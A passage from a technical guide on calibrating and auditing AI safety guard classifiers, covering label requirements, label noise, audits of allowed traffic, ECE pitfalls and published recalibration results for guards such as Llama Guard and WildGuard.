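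The choice of held-out data depends on what the operator wants to know. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract confidential text from a model's context, uses one split with new content and familiar attack templates, one with familiar content and new templates, and one in which both are new. For a guard that faces inventive attackers, new templates matter more than new content. Holding out whole sources is harder when a dataset contains only one class, as many public datasets do. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors of malicious prompts by leaving out one dataset at a time. Of its 17 datasets, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A test on an entirely malicious dataset can measure the miss rate but not the false-alarm rate, and it can't show whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the prompt is malicious. The operator therefore has to hold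 out several sources together so that the test set contains both classes.

Related items also carry less information than their number suggests. If items come in groups of m and their labels or errors have a correlation of ρ within a group, n items are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 prompts from ten templates, m is 50. If ρ is 0.5, the 500 prompts are worth about 20.

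### How many labels the map needs

Temperature scaling fits one parameter and Platt scaling fits two, so both need few labels. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares scaling methods with histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. The number of labels needed to bring the calibration error down to ε is proportional to 1/ε² for Platt scaling and to B/ε² for histogram binning with B bins. Halving the error takes four times the labels with either method. Ten bins take roughly ten times as many labels as a sigmoid, because each bin's frequency is estimated only from the labels in that bin, whereas every label helps fit the sigmoid's two parameters. The result for scaling holds only if some sigmoid comes within ε of the true probabilities.

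Kumar and colleagues also propose a compromise that fits a sigmoid and then replaces its outputs with their average in each of B bins. It needs on the order of 1/ε² + B labels. Because it produces only B different probabilities, the operator can measure its calibration error directly. With 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, its error was 35% lower than histogram binning's.

The methods rank in the same order in experiments as in theory. Khan and Misri measured how many labels per group each method needed to bring the average ECE below 65% of its original value. Temperature scaling needed 10, Platt scaling 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 labels per group, and at 320 its ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. They also cite CalArena, a comparison of about 2,000 experiments on tabular and image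 data, in which smooth maps beat binned ones. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports simulations with 128 to 8,192 items in which the error in the fitted temperature kept shrinking as the set grew.

These small numbers don't apply to a guard on live traffic. Khan and Misri's labels recorded whether an answer was right, and about 69% were, so even 20 items included plenty of both right and wrong answers. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 20 items has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones.

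The rarer class limits the precision. In a random sample with N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless items, the standard error of the intercept b is at least about

√(1/N₊ + 1/N₋)

With 10 harmful items among 1,000, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.32, so the fitted odds of harm could easily be off by a factor of 1.9 in either direction. The 990 harmless items contribute almost nothing to that error. With 100 harmful items among 10,000, the factor is 1.2. An operator can add harmful items from other sources to fit the slope more precisely, but this raises the prevalence of harm in the calibration set, so the intercept b then needs a correction.

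### How many labels the thresholds and the test need

Thresholds and tests usually need far more labels than the calibration map because they depend on rare events. Shire and Kim, for example, set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts. If such a threshold is set at the tenth-highest score from 1,000 random harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate is between 0.5% and 1.7% with 95% probability. At the fiftieth-highest score from 5,000, the range narrows to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

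For allowed items, the operator usually wants to show that harm is rare. Suppose annotators label 600 random allowed items and find none harmful. If the true rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)⁶⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.005, so the operator can be 95% confident that less than about 0.5% of allowed items are harmful. When no harmful items are found, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items, all harmless. One harmful item among the 600 raises the upper bound to 0.8%.

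Small samples can also give misleading estimates of how common violations are. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) gives the example of a platform where 2% of visible content breaks the rules. A sample of ten items will probably give an estimate of 0% or 10%. On large social networks, the rate can be as low as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Annotators there can go many days without finding a violation, so the system described in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) reports an upper bound instead of the rate itself.

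### Auditing the traffic the guard allows

In many systems, reviewers see only what the guard escalates or blocks, so the logs contain labels only for high scores. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call this the problem of selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Their examples include pre-trial release, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the other fields where the problem occurs. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as having to evaluate with data from the system one wants to improve.

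A map fitted only on escalated and blocked items has to extrapolate to scores below the allow threshold, where its errors matter most. Facebook (2021) reported a figure with a similar limit. Its systems had found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, but this share doesn't measure what they had missed. The company therefore relies on prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. It estimates prevalence by manually reviewing a sample of all views, and takes a separate sample of the content it acted on to find wrongful removals.

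*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which missing labels can be corrected for. Every item must have some chance of being labelled, and that chance must depend only on information the system has recorded. A random audit of allowed traffic meets both conditions by design. Each audited item is weighted by the inverse of its sampling rate, so an item from a 1% audit has weight 100. Weighting cannot correct for a sampling rate of zero, so the audit has to include even the lowest-scoring items.

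Suppose a guard handles 100,000 items in a week. Reviewers label everything it escalates or blocks and 1% of what it allows.

| Decision | Items | Labelled | Weight | Harmful, found | Harmful, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 95,000 | 950 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Escalated | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Blocked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,950 | | 2,604 | 3,000 |

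Weighting the labelled items lowers the estimated prevalence of harm from 44% to 3%. If reviewers stop all the escalated harm, the miss rate is 400/3,000, or 13%. This miss rate is a rough estimate because it depends on four items. The 95% interval for the number of harmful items allowed that week is about 110 to 1,020, which puts the miss rate between 4% and 28%.

To fit Platt scaling on these labels, the operator multiplies each item's loss by its weight w:

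L(a, b) = Σ w [ln(1 + exp(m)) − ym]

The average p′ over the week's traffic then matches the estimated prevalence of 3%. Unequal weights also make the fit less stable. The effective number of labels, commonly measured as (Σw)² / Σw², is about 1,050 here, although reviewers labelled 5,950.

An audit can find more harm with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious items more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that can select content in proportion to its views multiplied by a model's risk score, with a minimum probability so that every item can be selected. An operator could likewise audit 10% of the items just below the allow threshold, giving each a weight of 10, and 0.5% of the rest, giving each a weight of 200. A single harmful item from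 the second group would then count as 200, so the minimum rate shouldn't be too low.

The main model never answers a blocked prompt. Even in a full audit, annotators can therefore judge only the prompt, not whether the answer would have been harmful, unless the operator runs the prompt in a closed test environment.

### Wrong labels

Labelling errors set a floor under the harm rates that an operator can observe. If annotators flip a share e of labels at random, a group with a true harm rate r appears to have a rate of

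r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e = e + (1 − 2e)r

When e is below one half, the apparent rate is at least e. With 1% noise, a group of items with a true rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 1.49%, and a group with no harmful items appears to have a rate of 1%. The operator can solve the formula for r if e is known, but the answer is very sensitive to e. For the first group, assuming 1.4% noise instead of 1% would lower the estimate from 0.5% to 0.1%.

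In the audit above, 1% label noise would raise the count of harmful items from 4 to about 13. With each item weighted by 100, the estimated number of harmful items allowed would rise from 400 to 1,340. Label noise also distorts the calibration map. A perfectly calibrated guard whose logits are all 8 or −8 should get a temperature of 1, but with 1% of the labels flipped, the best temperature is 1.75, which would soften scores that were already correct.

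Rechecking a few items removes most of this noise. In the audit, a second annotator who sees neither the guard's score nor the first label can recheck the 13 items marked harmful and correct nearly all the false labels. This works because almost all the errors in a mostly harmless group are harmless items marked harmful. Rechecking those 13 items won't find harm that the first annotator missed. If annotators often miss subtle harm, experts also have to recheck a random sample of the items marked harmless. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly argues that finding noise in medical labels almost always requires domain experts.

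If rechecking is impossible and e is known, the operator can replace p′ in the loss with e + (1 − 2e)p′, so that the map fits the true labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses similar corrected losses to fit Platt and temperature scaling with several kinds of imperfect labels. The correction depends on how accurately the assumed noise matches the real errors, which are rarely random and tend to be concentrated in borderline cases and in attacks written to look harmless.

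### Disagreement and labels made by models

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of the labelling error rate e. It is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for his 145 new prompts, which is conventionally classed as almost perfect. If each annotator marked about 135 prompts as harmful, that kappa means they disagreed on two prompts, or 1.4%. The same disagreement would result if each annotator independently mislabelled 0.7% of prompts at random. Even with labels this good, mislabelled harmless prompts would outnumber harmful ones if only 0.5% of prompts were harmful.

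Some disagreement between annotators comes from an ambiguous policy, and more careful labelling won't remove it. Suppose three of five annotators call each of 100 items harmful. With majority labels, all 100 are harmful. If the operator uses the share of votes as the label, setting y = 0.6 in the loss, the harm rate is 60%. A guard that gives these items p = 0.6 is calibrated to the vote shares but badly underconfident relative to the majority labels. The operator has to choose one type of label and use it for all three sets. Dropping disputed items is worse than either option, because it removes the hardest cases and makes the guard look more accurate than it is.

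Language models now produce many of the labels. Pinterest uses them to measure violations, and Meta has begun using AI tools for the same purpose, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Models are cheap enough to label the thousands of items needed when harm is rare, but they may make the same mistakes as the guard. If both miss the same disguised attack, the item enters the calibration set with a harmless label and a low score from the guard, so the guard's error looks like a correct prediction.

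A vote among several models doesn't solve this if they make the same mistakes, and the voting rule can be ambiguous. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) describes a dataset in which a prompt is malicious if at least two models call it malicious and benign if at least one calls it benign. As written, a prompt with two votes for malicious and one for benign meets both conditions.

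Khan and Misri checked their model-made labels with a second model. The two models agreed on 1,028 of 1,065 items, and limiting the data to those items lowered the ECE after recalibration only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.070. This check rules out errors on which the models differ, but it can't detect errors they share. Finding those requires people to label a random sample of the same items, including ones with low scores. The operator can then estimate the labelling model's error rate for each range of scores.

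Labels also change when the instructions to annotators do. The Post Millennial quotes a report in which Meta attributed a rise in measured nudity, violence and bullying largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Similar changes can put a guard's p′ out of calibration even when the guard and its traffic stay the same. The operator should therefore store the version of the labelling instructions with each label and refit the map when the instructions change.

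## Checking the fit, with results from published guard models

A map that fits the calibration set well may still be wrong on other items, so the operator applies it to the test set and compares p′ with the observed harm rates. In published tests of guard models, the outcome ranged from no improvement to an ECE one-sixth as large. The results vary partly because of differences in the guards and calibration data, and partly because calibration was measured differently across studies.

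### The checking procedure

The operator starts with a reliability diagram for the test set, which should plot p′ instead of verdict confidence so that errors in "safe" verdicts can't offset errors in "harmful" ones. Each point also needs a confidence interval. Suppose a bin has an average p′ of 0.18, and 5 of its 50 items are harmful. The observed rate is 10%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 21%, so the gap could be chance. With 50 harmful items out of 500, the interval is 8% to 13%, and p′ is clearly too high. If the test set contains many copies of the same jailbreak template, these intervals are too narrow. A bootstrap that resamples whole templates with replacement gives more realistic ones.

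The Brier score and NLL should both fall after recalibration. If ECE falls but NLL rises, the new probabilities are probably worse for some items that the bins hide. The operator should also compare both scores with those of a constant prediction equal to the harm rate π, because a constant can have an ECE of zero. Its scores are

Brier = π(1 − π)
NLL = −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)

At a harm rate of 3%, always predicting a probability of 0.03 gives a Brier score of 0.029 and a log loss of 0.135. A guard with a Brier score of 0.025 is therefore only slightly better than this constant prediction, although 0.025 looks low.

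The general-purpose models that Hu tested as moderators fail this comparison. Half of the items in his benchmark are harmful, so the base-rate prediction is 0.5, which has an NLL of 0.693. Before recalibration, all six models had a higher NLL, from 0.730 for OLMo-2-7B to 2.441 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 80% of items, but its NLL was high because it was very confident in its mistakes.

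Before the final test, the operator should repeat the fit on many random splits of the calibration set to see how much the results vary. Hu split his pooled items in half 20 times, fitting a temperature on one half and measuring ECE on the other. For Gemma-2-9B, the temperature averaged 6.2 (standard deviation 0.3) and the ECE after scaling averaged 0.037 (standard deviation 0.011). To compare two maps, the operator should take the difference between their results on each split, so that both are measured on the same items.

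The last check is to count harmful items in a narrow range around each threshold. Suppose the operator allows everything below p′ = 0.02, but items with p′ near 0.02 are harmful 6% of the time. The risk there is three times what the operator expects, but the error adds little to ECE because it is only four percentage points and affects few items. If the map is right, about 40 of 2,000 items with p′ near 0.02 should be harmful, and a count outside 28 to 52 would be evidence against it. The operator should also compare the sum of p′ over all allowed items with the number that are harmful.

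Some guards have almost no scores near any useful threshold, and a histogram shows this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two ways of building a guard for images and text. For a guard that outputs only a label, a single temperature reduced the ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. A guard that reasons before giving its verdict had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. When limited to flagging at most 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

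Lek and colleagues also count overconfident errors, which are wrong verdicts with confidence above 90%. This count is useful for comparing guards as released, but it is a poor test of a temperature because a high enough T removes every overconfident error without correcting any verdicts.

### What can distort ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts with confidence 0.91, of which 97% are right, and 1,000 with confidence 0.99, of which 93% are right. With ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1, all the verdicts fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. With 15 bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and ECE is 0.06. Guards are prone to this problem because many of their scores are extreme. Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of items, divide the crowded end more finely. Hu computed ECE on his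 data with both kinds of bin, and the results never differed by more than 0.003.

Small test sets make ECE too high. In a bin of k items, chance alone makes the observed rate differ from p by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/k) on average, and ECE adds up the sizes of these differences, so they don't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated guard whose scores are spread evenly over ten bins, ECE is roughly 1/√n on n items, or 0.07 for 200 items and 0.01 for 10,000. The bias is smaller for a guard with mostly scores near 0 or 1. After scaling, five of Hu's six models had an average ECE between 0.035 and 0.051 on about 700 items, and much of that could be noise. An operator can estimate the noise by randomly labeling each item positive with probability p′, computing ECE on those labels, and repeating a thousand times. If the real ECE falls within the usual range of the simulated ones, the test set gives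 no reason to change the map.

Pooling several datasets reduces the noise but lets errors in different datasets offset each other. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.127 on Hu's seven benchmarks pooled together. On the individual benchmarks, its ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 and averaged 0.172. An operator who serves several kinds of traffic should look at both the pooled and per-dataset figures.

Hu also reports ECE separately for truly harmful and truly harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. Even a calibrated guard can have nonzero ECE on these groups, because splitting items by their true label makes the harm rate 100% in one group and 0% in the other, whatever the score. Suppose a guard gives 100 items p = 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. The guard is calibrated, and it calls every item harmful with confidence 0.8. It is right on all 80 harmful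 items, so the gap between accuracy and confidence there is 0.2, and wrong on all 20 harmless items, where the gap is 0.8.

Recalibration can make ECE much worse when it is measured on harmful or harmless items alone. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, a flagged item is harmful 52% of the time and an unflagged one 34% of the time. If the guard were recalibrated to give exactly those two probabilities, it would be calibrated, but its ECE would fall from 0.73 to 0.49 on harmless items and rise from 0.03 to 0.49 on harmful ones. The miss rate and false-alarm rate describe the guard's imbalance more directly. Grouping items by the guard's verdict instead of by their true label, as Gupta and Ramdas recommend, avoids the problem.

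### Fitting on one benchmark and testing on others

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad audit of guard calibration, covering nine guards from 2023 and 2024. Six of them classified prompts from seven benchmarks, and all nine classified responses from four others. A twelfth dataset contained jailbreak attacks. They measured ECE on verdict confidence, with 15 bins. For each guard, they fitted one temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose harmless prompts are worded like its harmful ones, and applied it to all the other datasets.

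The table gives the average ECE in per cent before and after scaling. XSTest is one of the seven prompt benchmarks, so the third column leaves it out.

| Guard | Prompts | Prompts without XSTest | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 → 26.3 | 29.8 → 29.1 | 22.7 → 19.4 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 → 22.2 | 24.7 → 24.0 | 23.2 → 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 → 16.1 | 16.5 → 16.9 | 24.0 → 22.0 |
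| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 → 22.8 | 22.6 → 23.5 | 26.1 → 24.2 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 → 21.7 | 22.5 → 23.5 | 19.4 → 18.9 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 → 14.0 | 16.0 → 15.6 | 18.8 → 18.3 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 → 26.2 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 → 14.6 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 → 14.5 |

Temperature scaling barely improved calibration on prompts. Most of Llama Guard's improvement came from XSTest. Without XSTest, no guard's average changed by more than one percentage point, and three of the six got worse. Calibration on responses improved for eight of the nine guards, although XSTest consists of prompts. The exception was MD-Judge, whose reliability diagrams showed no general overconfidence, so the temperature probably softened scores that were already about right.

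The averages include two prompt benchmarks that contain only harmful items. Even a calibrated guard can have a nonzero ECE on such benchmarks. A guard that called everything harmful with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero on both.

Liu and colleagues also tested contextual calibration, which needs no labels. The operator first runs the guard on a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any difference between the verdicts' probabilities as bias. The operator then divides each verdict's probability on a real item by its probability on the blank input and renormalises. This subtracts a constant from z, so it is equivalent to Platt scaling with a = 1 and an intercept set by the blank input.

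Unlike temperature scaling, this method can move the guard's decision boundary. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards, though never by more than three percentage points, and raised it for the sixth, WildGuard, from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave the blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method added 5.3 to every logit. That lowered its ECE to 0.2% or less on the two benchmarks that are entirely harmful, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless. On responses, the method worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards, which suggests that a guard's verdict on a blank input is a poor substitute for labels.

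A related method, batch calibration, replaces the blank input with the guard's average probabilities on a batch of unlabelled items. If the whole batch is harmful, the method treats a correctly high average as bias. It raised WildGuard's ECE on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, from 6.3% to 30.6%.

Jailbreak prompts gave the worst results. Liu and colleagues used prompts from automated attacks in HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models resist harmful requests. The XSTest temperature lowered ECE from 69.3% to 65.6% for Llama Guard, from 46.2% to 44.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 34.9% to 34.3% for WildGuard. WildGuard's verdicts on these prompts were mostly right, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its probabilities were still unreliable. Contextual calibration lowered ECE more than the temperature did for most guards, but every ECE remained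 above 26%.

The guards were generally better calibrated on the responses to these attacks. The XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.8% to 8.8%, but it raised MD-Judge's from 12.9% to 17.2%. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on 69 responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on 45 responses from Solar. With so few responses, chance alone can produce an ECE of 12% to 15%, so the Llama 2 figure could be due to chance, but the Solar figure is too high for that.

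### Fitting on matching data

Liu and colleagues then fitted new temperatures for three guards on 100 examples from the training split of WildGuardMix, one of the benchmarks in the audit. The table compares ECE on the test split, again in per cent.

| Guard | Task | Before | XSTest temperature | WildGuardMix temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Prompts | 26.8 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
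| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard | Responses | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Responses | 12.8 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Responses | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

Matching data helped every time, but the remaining errors on prompts were large. One likely reason is that temperature scaling has no intercept to shift the logits. Llama Guard missed 61% of the harmful prompts in this test split and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Given those rates and the class sizes, about 33% of the prompts it called safe were harmful, as were 93% of those it called harmful. The corresponding log-odds are −0.7 and 2.5. Temperature scaling can produce both only if the logits behind "harmful" verdicts are about 3.5 times as large in magnitude as those behind "safe" verdicts. Platt scaling could shift the boundary instead, but the audit didn't include it.

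Hu's results were much better. His benchmark, Safety-Flag, combines seven existing datasets with about 200 items each, half harmful and half harmless. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, and they cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on the held-out halves. Mistral-7B improved the most, from 0.198 to 0.035. Scaling changed no verdicts, which is true of any temperature. Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, still had the highest ECE, 0.118.

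Hu reports temperatures only for the general-purpose models. He also measured four dedicated guards, whose ECE ranged from 0.076 to 0.178. For the general-purpose models, he compared the token probabilities with the confidence the models stated in words. Stated confidence was better calibrated for all six before scaling. After scaling, the token probabilities had the lower ECE for every model except OLMo-2-7B, and they also ranked the models' errors better.

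*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports the lowest errors. It tests 18 guards from four families, including Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, on ten benchmarks. The guards' ECE ranged from 6% to 28% as released, and in most cases fell below 2.5% after recalibration with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression. If the calibration labels came from the same benchmarks as the test items, these results depend on having matching labels, and an operator who can fit only on a public benchmark will probably see a smaller improvement.

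The study then uses the recalibrated scores in a cascade, where a guard with 2 billion parameters classifies every item and passes the uncertain ones to a guard with 8 billion. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the larger guard's, and inference cost fell by 55%, to 45% of the larger guard's. If cost is proportional to model size, running the small guard on every item accounts for 25 of those 45 percentage points, and the other 20 imply that about one item in five went to the large guard.

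Recalibration may have contributed little to that saving. Temperature scaling doesn't change which fifth of the items has the lowest confidence, so the operator could get the same cascade by choosing a threshold on the raw scores. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) similarly concludes that the share of inputs a cheaper model can handle depends mainly on how well the scores rank them. It still recommends recalibration because it brings error rates closer to the operator's target when data is limited. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can change which items go to the large guard, because its intercept moves the point of least confidence.

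### Why the results differ

The WildGuardMix comparison is the best test of how much matching data matters, because only the calibration data changed. With XSTest temperatures, ECE before scaling was 0.9 to 1.1 times ECE after scaling. With matching data, the ratio was 1.2 to 1.4. This is an improvement, but well below the 2.8 to 6.0 that Hu found, so matching data explains only part of the difference. When Khan and Misri held out whole datasets, recalibration kept about three-fifths of its benefit on the unfamiliar data, which also suggests that matching data is only part of the explanation.

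The limit on T may explain some of the rest. Liu and colleagues capped the temperature at 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, fitted temperatures to six dedicated guards, and four of those also stopped at 5.

The test data also differed. Hu fitted and tested on random halves of one pool with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, so the harm rate was nearly the same in both. He also computed a single ECE over the whole pool, which lets errors in different benchmarks offset each other. Liu and colleagues computed ECE separately for each prompt benchmark and averaged the results. The share of harmful items in those benchmarks ranged from 13% to 100%, so one temperature is unlikely to suit them all.

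An operator can find out which explanation applies to a particular guard by fitting a temperature and a Platt map on matching labels, fitting another of each on a public benchmark, and scoring all four on the same items. If both maps fitted on the benchmark do badly, the calibration data are at fault. If the temperature does badly even when fitted on matching labels, but the Platt map fitted on the same labels does well, the guard needs an intercept. The temperature should have no upper limit in this test, since a limit could make temperature scaling look worse than it is.

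### Training guards to be better calibrated

Changing a guard's training can improve its calibration without a calibration set, but can also change its verdicts. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues trained to score the text itself under each label, had an average ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. But the largest Qwen3Guard ranked items slightly better, with an average AUPRC of 94.1 to LLaDA-Guard's 92.7, so recalibrating Qwen3Guard may be the better choice for an operator with enough labeled examples. In its standard setting, LLaDA-Guard also has to reconstruct parts of the text six times for each item.

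A guard's score can change sharply when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. To reduce this, Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase each response, scored them all with the guard, and trained the guard to bring the scores towards a shared target. The target is a percentile of the guard's own scores, so the method needs no human labels. They then compared this training with temperature scaling on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels.

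| Guard | ECE as released | Temperature only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

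For the Llama Guard models, the training lowered ECE about as much as temperature scaling did. It also raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the combination is best for every model family, but the smaller Granite Guardian was best calibrated as released. The training raised ECE for both Granite models and made them underconfident; their best temperatures afterwards were 0.75 and 0.57.

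Both ShieldGemma models were right on only 48% of items, and their fitted temperatures reached the limit of 5. A much higher temperature would lower their ECE to about 0.02, but only by pushing every confidence towards 0.5.

*UniGuard* (2026) adds a penalty for poor calibration to the training loss and measures the effect on escalation. The authors chose a confidence threshold on a development set so that the guard would decide at least 80% of items automatically and escalate the rest to reviewers. On three other benchmarks, the guard decided about three-quarters of the items when trained with the penalty, but only about two-fifths when trained without it, which would have sent reviewers far more items than planned. Fitting a temperature after training and choosing the threshold again on the same development set could not have closed that gap, because the guard would still have escalated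 the same items.

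## Errors that rescaling the score cannot correct

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, keep items in the order of their logits. If a harmless prompt scores above a harmful one before recalibration, it still does afterwards. Recalibration therefore can't correct mistakes in the guard's ranking or separate items that the guard scores the same.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

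Let m be a strictly increasing map, so that m(z₁) > m(z₂) exactly when z₁ > z₂. Two facts follow:

1. The map keeps the order of every pair of scores, so the ranking and AUROC stay the same.
2. If t is the k-th highest score, m(t) is the k-th highest score after mapping, and m(z) ≥ m(t) exactly when z ≥ t. A rule that flags the top k items therefore flags the same ones.

A team that reviews the 500 highest-scoring prompts each day will see the same 500 whatever temperature the operator fits. Scaling does change the decisions of a rule with an absolute threshold. For example, a rule that blocks everything with p at or above 0.9 blocks items with z of at least 2.2 on the raw scores, but only those with z of at least 8.8 after scaling with T = 4. The operator could get the same decisions by moving the threshold on the raw score. Recalibration makes it easier to choose a threshold, but adds no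 combination of miss rate and false-alarm rate that wasn't already available. For the same reason, Hu's temperatures left the guards' risk–coverage curves unchanged.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, compared the two kinds of rule on 44 image classifiers. Each classifier accepted a prediction only if its confidence reached a threshold. They fitted Platt scaling to each classifier's confidence on clean images, then applied it to photographs of those images on a screen or in print. Their quantile rule set the threshold to accept 80% of clean development images. Under this rule, decisions were the same with and without Platt scaling for all 88 pairs of classifier and image source. The table gives the averages for the screen photographs.

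| Rule | Accepted, raw | Accepted, Platt | Errors among accepted, raw | Errors among accepted, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 53.1% | 53.1% | 10.48% | 10.48% |
| Confidence ≥ 0.9 | 48.4% | 47.6% | 7.92% | 5.44% |
| Confidence ≥ 0.7 | 60.2% | 60.8% | 14.03% | 13.26% |
| Confidence ≥ 0.5 | 70.3% | 71.2% | 19.78% | 20.60% |

Platt scaling only shifts the threshold along each classifier's existing ranking, so it cannot improve any one classifier's discrimination. At 0.9, errors still fell by almost a third while coverage hardly changed, probably because the threshold became stricter for overconfident classifiers and looser for others, which improved the average. At 0.5, the error rate went up.

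Isotonic regression is an exception to both facts because its flat steps can make different scores equal. A rule meant to accept the top 80% may then accept more, as Wei and colleagues note. Rounding p′ to a few decimal places has the same effect.

### How an intercept reorders a review queue

Many review queues start with the guard's lowest-confidence verdicts instead of its highest scores. Confidence in a verdict depends on how far z is from zero, so it isn't an increasing function of z, and the proof above doesn't cover these queues.

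Temperature scaling preserves the order of a two-verdict guard's confidences because dividing by T multiplies every logit's distance from zero by the same factor. Platt scaling with an intercept can change that order. Suppose the guard gives one prompt a logit of 3 and another a logit of −2. It calls the first harmful with confidence 0.953 and the second safe with confidence 0.881, so if the least confident verdicts are reviewed first, the second prompt goes ahead of the first. If the fitted map subtracts 2 from every logit, the logits become 1 and −4, the confidences become 0.731 and 0.982, and the first prompt is reviewed before the second.

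This can make a large difference to what reviewers catch. In the earlier example, the guard's logits are all 2 too high, and equal numbers of items are at z = −1, 1, 3 and 5. If reviewers can check half the items and start with those of lowest raw confidence, they check the items at −1 and 1. The guard decides the rest alone and calls them all harmful, which is wrong for 27% of the items at 3 and 5% of those at 5, or 16% of the items it decides. If reviewers instead start with the items of lowest confidence after Platt scaling, they check those at 1 and 3. The guard then decides the items at −1 and 5 and is wrong on 5% of them, with no extra work for the reviewers.

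AUROC for harm is the same in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the improvement. The map moved the centre of the queue from z = 0 to z = 2, where harmful and harmless items are equally common, without adding information about any item. Wei and colleagues could not have seen this effect, because they fitted Platt scaling to the confidence instead of to a signed score.

### Different risks behind one score

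Suppose a guard gives p = 0.30 to 1,000 questions about household chemicals, of which 5% are harmful, and to 1,000 questions about getting into locked accounts, of which 55% are harmful. The score is perfectly calibrated, because 600 of the 2,000 questions, or 30%, are harmful. An operator who automatically allows items with a risk below 10% would like to allow the chemistry questions, but rescaling the score can't make that possible. Both groups have the same score, so any function of it gives them the same value.

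A decomposition of the Brier score measures this loss. Group the items by their value of p. Let group k contain a share w of the items, with probability pₖ and observed harm rate rₖ, and let π be the harm rate overall. Within the group, the average of (pₖ − y)² is (pₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ). The average of rₖ(1 − rₖ) over all groups equals π(1 − π) minus the variance of the group rates. Putting these together gives

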